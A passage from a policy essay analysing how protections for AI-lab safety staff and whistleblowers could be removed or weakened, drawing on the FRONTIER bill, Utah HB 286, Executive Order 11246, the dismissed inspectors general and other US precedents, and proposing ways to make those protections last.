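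Utah lost a proposed staff protection in a similar way. Its HB 286 would have given whistleblowers at AI developers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The letter opposed the whole bill, so the whistleblower section may have had little to do with the outcome. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since beaten a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 39 points, and Keith reports that Fiefia will bring the bill back. His win suggests that state politicians can survive a dispute with the White House over AI, even when they belong to the president's party.

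### The missing anti-retaliation section

A protection can also be dropped while a bill is still a draft. Section 113 of the June draft would have forbidden AI companies to retaliate against employees or independent contractors who lawfully reported a breach of federal AI law. Its remedies were almost the same as those in Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, described the section as raising leading state laws on retaliation to a national standard. That description overstated its coverage, because SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law.

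The July bill has no such section, most likely because the sponsors split the draft by congressional committee. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as the text for one part of the earlier draft, and Trahan's announcement called it an update of the commerce-related parts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A third committee, Education and Workforce, normally handles employment rights, so keeping section 113 would have let another chairman delay the bill.

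If this explanation is right, the sponsors postponed the section rather than rejecting it. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) still places the bill within the broader framework of the June draft, and Grassley's bill is still pending. But with the audits and the staff protections now separated, Congress could pass the first without the second. Section 113 could disappear without anyone voting against whistleblower protections, whereas SB 53's opponents had to ask for amendments to narrow that bill's coverage.

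Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is slightly too harsh in saying that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Section 4(g) of the U.S. House of Representatives text would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce. But the Under Secretary must review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. A skipped test is usually not a critical safety incident, and the bill would not protect an employee whose manager guessed that she had sent the report.

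### Contractor rules revoked by order and by resolution

In 1965 President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which banned discrimination by federal contractors and required them to take active steps towards equal employment. The order lasted 59 years under presidents of both parties, until President Trump revoked it by signing another order on 21 January 2025. Contractors could continue following the old rules for 90 days.

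Contractors' duties towards disabled workers and veterans remain in force because Congress put them in statutes in the 1970s. But the Labor Department suspended its enforcement of those laws too, and workers got little help from them for about five months, until enforcement resumed in July 2025.

Contractors' employees also kept their right to sue for discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but they lost the audits and compulsory plans, which could reveal a problem before anyone sued. Similarly, if a president cancelled a contractor rule protecting AI safety staff, a researcher with a personal right granted by Congress could still challenge her own dismissal, but no official would be checking on the rest of her team.

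Congress can remove a new regulation almost as easily. In August 2016 the Obama administration completed a rule requiring companies that bid for large federal contracts to disclose their recent violations of labour law. A Texas court blocked most of it that October. In March 2017 the Senate voted 49 to 48 to annul the rule, as the House had already done, and Trump signed the resolution.

The Senate needed only a simple majority because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 exempts such resolutions from the usual 60-vote threshold. The Act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Annulment is therefore harder to undo than an ordinary repeal, which the next administration can reverse.

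A new Congress can overturn rules that agencies finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. If a regulator issued a condition protecting staff in late 2028, the Congress that takes office in January 2029 could overturn it this way. If the regulator issued the same condition in 2027, a later government would normally have to use the slower repeal process.

### The dismissed inspectors general

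Legal protections can also fail because an official ignores them. A president may dismiss the inspectors general who receive contractors' whistleblower complaints, but a 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, specific reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, and cited only changing priorities.

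Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone. If she had, the president could have given the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, so she did not think they had suffered irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement.

Those dismissed included the inspectors general for the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. If a safety researcher had complained that January about a faulty model in a veterans' hospital, the office handling her complaint would have suddenly lost its inspector general. Her complaint could still have succeeded, because deputies kept the offices running. But a deputy who has just seen the administration dismiss their boss may hesitate to report against a company the administration favours.

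The ruling exposes a weakness in any protection that consists only of notice. The 2022 law set a procedure for dismissing an inspector general but hardly limited the president's reasons, so a court could do little after he ignored the procedure. The data protection officer in *Leistritz* did better because German law limited her employer's reasons for dismissing her. The model licence condition requires 30 days' notice before a developer removes its safety lead, and it should add that a dismissal without notice has no effect. The developer would then owe the safety lead her salary and position until it had complied, and the regulator could use the time to examine the developer's reasons.

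### The audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, shows how a government can weaken a regulator it has failed to abolish. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Senate dropped the proposal after its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it did not belong in a budget bill and so would have needed 60 votes.

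However, the SEC also approves the board's budget. For 2026 it approved about $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before. One cut of that size may only remove waste, but five in a row would shrink the budget by 39% without any vote in Congress. The board collects its income from public companies, which protects it from Congress's yearly spending decisions but not from the SEC.

The FRONTIER bill would leave the regulator of AI evaluators with less secure funding. The June draft authorised $100 million a year until 2029 for the office that would license evaluators, and let it charge fees to evaluators and large developers. The July bill provides a fee to cover the cost of registering developers, but its official summary mentions no money for licensing evaluators.

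Even without cutting the budget, an unwilling administration might be able to keep very large developers from ever having to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). That duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on the work, so it would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed none. Evaluators could sue over the delay, but few nonprofits can afford years of litigation to obtain a licence. Congress could set a fixed date after which a developer without a licensed IVO must accept an assessment by a government testing institute.

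### Thresholds and job descriptions

The FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under its rules, but not lower them. Every two years the Under Secretary would have to consider whether an increase is warranted. Some increases would be reasonable, because inflation gradually brings smaller companies over a fixed revenue threshold and a model that was dangerous in 2026 may be ordinary by 2030.

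But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which can justify lowering the computing threshold. Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations today to train a model that can help with a cyberattack, and better methods halve that figure every year. After three years, the developer would need an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. A new company could then build the same dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer under the bill, and only Congress could change that.

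The sponsors had already narrowed the rules between the two drafts. The June version from the U.S. House of Representatives required any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to retain a licensed IVO. The July bill raises the threshold to $5 billion over three years, so a developer earning $1 billion a year would no longer need one. The sponsors tightened other duties, however, for example by cutting the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

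Companies can also move work away from the people a law protects. American mutual funds usually have no employees of their own and pay advisory firms to run them. Two employees of firms advising the Fidelity funds said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about the funds. The firms argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected only employees of public companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), 12 years after the Act was passed, the Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the law would otherwise have protected almost nobody in the industry. An AI developer that moved its safety tests to a contractor could try the same argument, and it would probably win under SB 53, which doesn't cover contractors.

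A developer could also shrink its safety team gradually. The model licence condition requires notice when a developer cuts a team's budget by more than a quarter. Four successive cuts of 20% would not require notice, yet they would leave the team with 41% of its original budget. The condition should therefore apply to the total cut over two years.

Automation is harder to deal with. A developer might dismiss 30 of its 40 safety researchers and spend their salaries on AI agents that run the same tests, leaving the team's budget unchanged. The tests might improve, but an agent cannot complain to a regulator in the way a worker can, and the company decides how to train it. The regulator could also require notice when the number of people falls by a quarter. That would not stop the change, but someone outside the company could ask who will now object if a test goes badly.

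### Who can remove each protection

The times in this table are estimates for an ordinary case.

| Protection | Who can remove it | What they have to do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Pass a repeal, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and sign it | Months to years |
| State statute | The state legislature and governor, or Congress | Repeal it, or pass a federal law that overrides it | One legislative session or longer |
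| Regulator's rule, including a licence condition | The regulator, or Congress if the rule is new | The regulator proposes a repeal, takes comments and gives reasons. Congress passes a resolution by simple majority | One to two years for the regulator, weeks for Congress |
| Executive order on contractors | The president | Sign a new order | One day |
| Clause in a single contract | The agency and the supplier | Agree to drop it, or leave it out of the next contract | Days, or until the contract ends |
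| Accreditation standard | The body that writes it, or a government that relies on it | Revise the standard, or stop requiring accreditation | Years for a revision, months for a government |
| Company policy | The company | Give reasonable notice, and publish a justification if the promise is in an SB 53 framework | Days to weeks |
| Union contract | The company and the union | Agree to change it, or wait for it to expire | Up to about three years |

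Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 20% chance that a president wants to remove a protection, and that Congress would agree 30% of the time. An executive order would then have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, and a statute about 54%. The 1965 order lasted nearly six decades, so 20% is far too high for a policy that both parties accept, but it may be about right for one that they dispute.

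### What slows removal

A statute is the best protection against a hostile president, but it helps much less if officials refuse to enforce it. Most of the other measures are meant to ensure that someone else can enforce it.

The duty to give reasons is useful when a court can restore what an agency removed. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The government then rewrote the rule. If an AI regulator repealed a condition protecting staff, it would likewise have to explain why it no longer accepted the evidence behind the condition.

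This duty only slows a determined agency. The Court held in 2009 that an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, as long as it gives good reasons. The duty does not apply to a president who cancels a predecessor's order. But in *State Farm*, about 20 months passed between the agency's cancellation and the Court's ruling, and in that time an election or an accident can change what a government wants.

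Article 25 of the EU whistleblower directive lets member states give whistleblowers more protection than the directive requires, and forbids them to use its introduction as a reason to reduce the protection they already gave. The ban doesn't cover every reduction. In *Mangold* (2005), which concerned a similar clause in a directive on fixed-term work, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may still reduce protection for reasons unconnected with that directive. The EU can also amend the whistleblower directive.

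Such a clause would still be valuable in the United States, where the most immediate threat is a federal AI law that weakens rights under state law, by accident or as part of a bargain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides that nothing in its whistleblower section diminishes a worker's rights under any other federal or state law. Congress could copy that sentence into the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors would give up little, since their clause on state laws does not mention retaliation.

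Personal rights and licence conditions back each other up to some extent. If a regulator loses interest, a worker can still sue, as contractors' employees could after January 2025, and an inspector can continue investigating even if she settles. If each protection had a 50% chance of surviving ten years, independently of the other, there would be a 75% chance that at least one survived. The true figure would be lower, because a Congress that repealed one might well repeal the other. Putting one in state law and the other in federal law would make a joint repeal less likely.

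The FRONTIER bill would also let state attorneys general who opt in sue a developer that broke a promise it made to staff in its safety framework, even if the federal government did nothing. In November, Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, so more states may be willing to act against the administration's wishes.

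Under this part of the bill, if the federal attorney general sues first, states cannot sue over the same violations while that case continues, or after it ends in a binding result. An attorney general friendly to a developer could therefore block the states by suing the developer and settling for very little. Congress could fix this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement after hearing from the states.

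Independent funding protects a regulator only if nobody hostile to it controls the payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on Congress's yearly budget. But in February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half. An AI regulator would be safer with a fee that developers pay automatically, at a rate fixed in the statute. Congress could still lower the rate, but it would have to amend the statute openly.

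Yearly reports are the weakest of these measures because they do not stop anything, but they cost little and can reveal gradual losses that nobody would otherwise notice. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Government Accountability Office's yearly report on threats to IVOs' independence would also count the licensed IVOs and recommend changes. That office is fairly safe from the president because only Congress can remove its head. The bill should also require it to count dismissals of safety staff, changes in the size of safety teams, and evaluators whose contracts developers ended early. Congress would then at least know if four small cuts had removed most of a team.

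### The case for rules that are easy to revise

This assumes that the protection is worth keeping. Critics of durable rules can argue that legislators understand AI poorly, that the technology changes every few months, and that a mistake in a statute may last for decades. In 1986, for example, the US Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without an ordinary search warrant. This made some sense when people downloaded their messages instead of keeping them on a server. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill. A flawed rule about AI laboratories might take even longer to correct if some members defended it.

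Temporary rules can also be easier to pass. Section 4712, for example, became permanent only after a trial. A legislator who doubts that a safety team needs a fixed budget might accept one for three years. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state laws by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By the same reasoning, three years may be too long to keep a mistaken rule in force.

The critics are right about numbers and technical definitions. Nobody knows how much computing power a safety team will need in 2030, or whether training compute will still be a good measure of danger. A regulator should be able to raise or lower these figures within months, as long as it publishes its reasons.

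The argument is much less convincing for the ban on retaliation. The nuclear regulator's version has worked for several types of reactor because it covers how managers treat people, not how the reactor operates. A developer should not punish a researcher for an honest warning about any model, including kinds that don't exist yet. Requirements to give written reasons for a dismissal and to let evaluators report obstruction also make sense for any kind of model. These rules may need better wording after a few years, but it is hard to think of a technical advance that would make them harmful.

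An expiry date is also a risky way to keep a rule under review. The law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust rules expired at the end of September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time, despite broad support from both parties. Congress revived it only temporarily that November, and the June AI draft included an extension to 2035. A staff protection would have fewer powerful supporters. It would be safer to keep the protection in force unless Congress votes to end it, and to require the regulator to report on it every two years.
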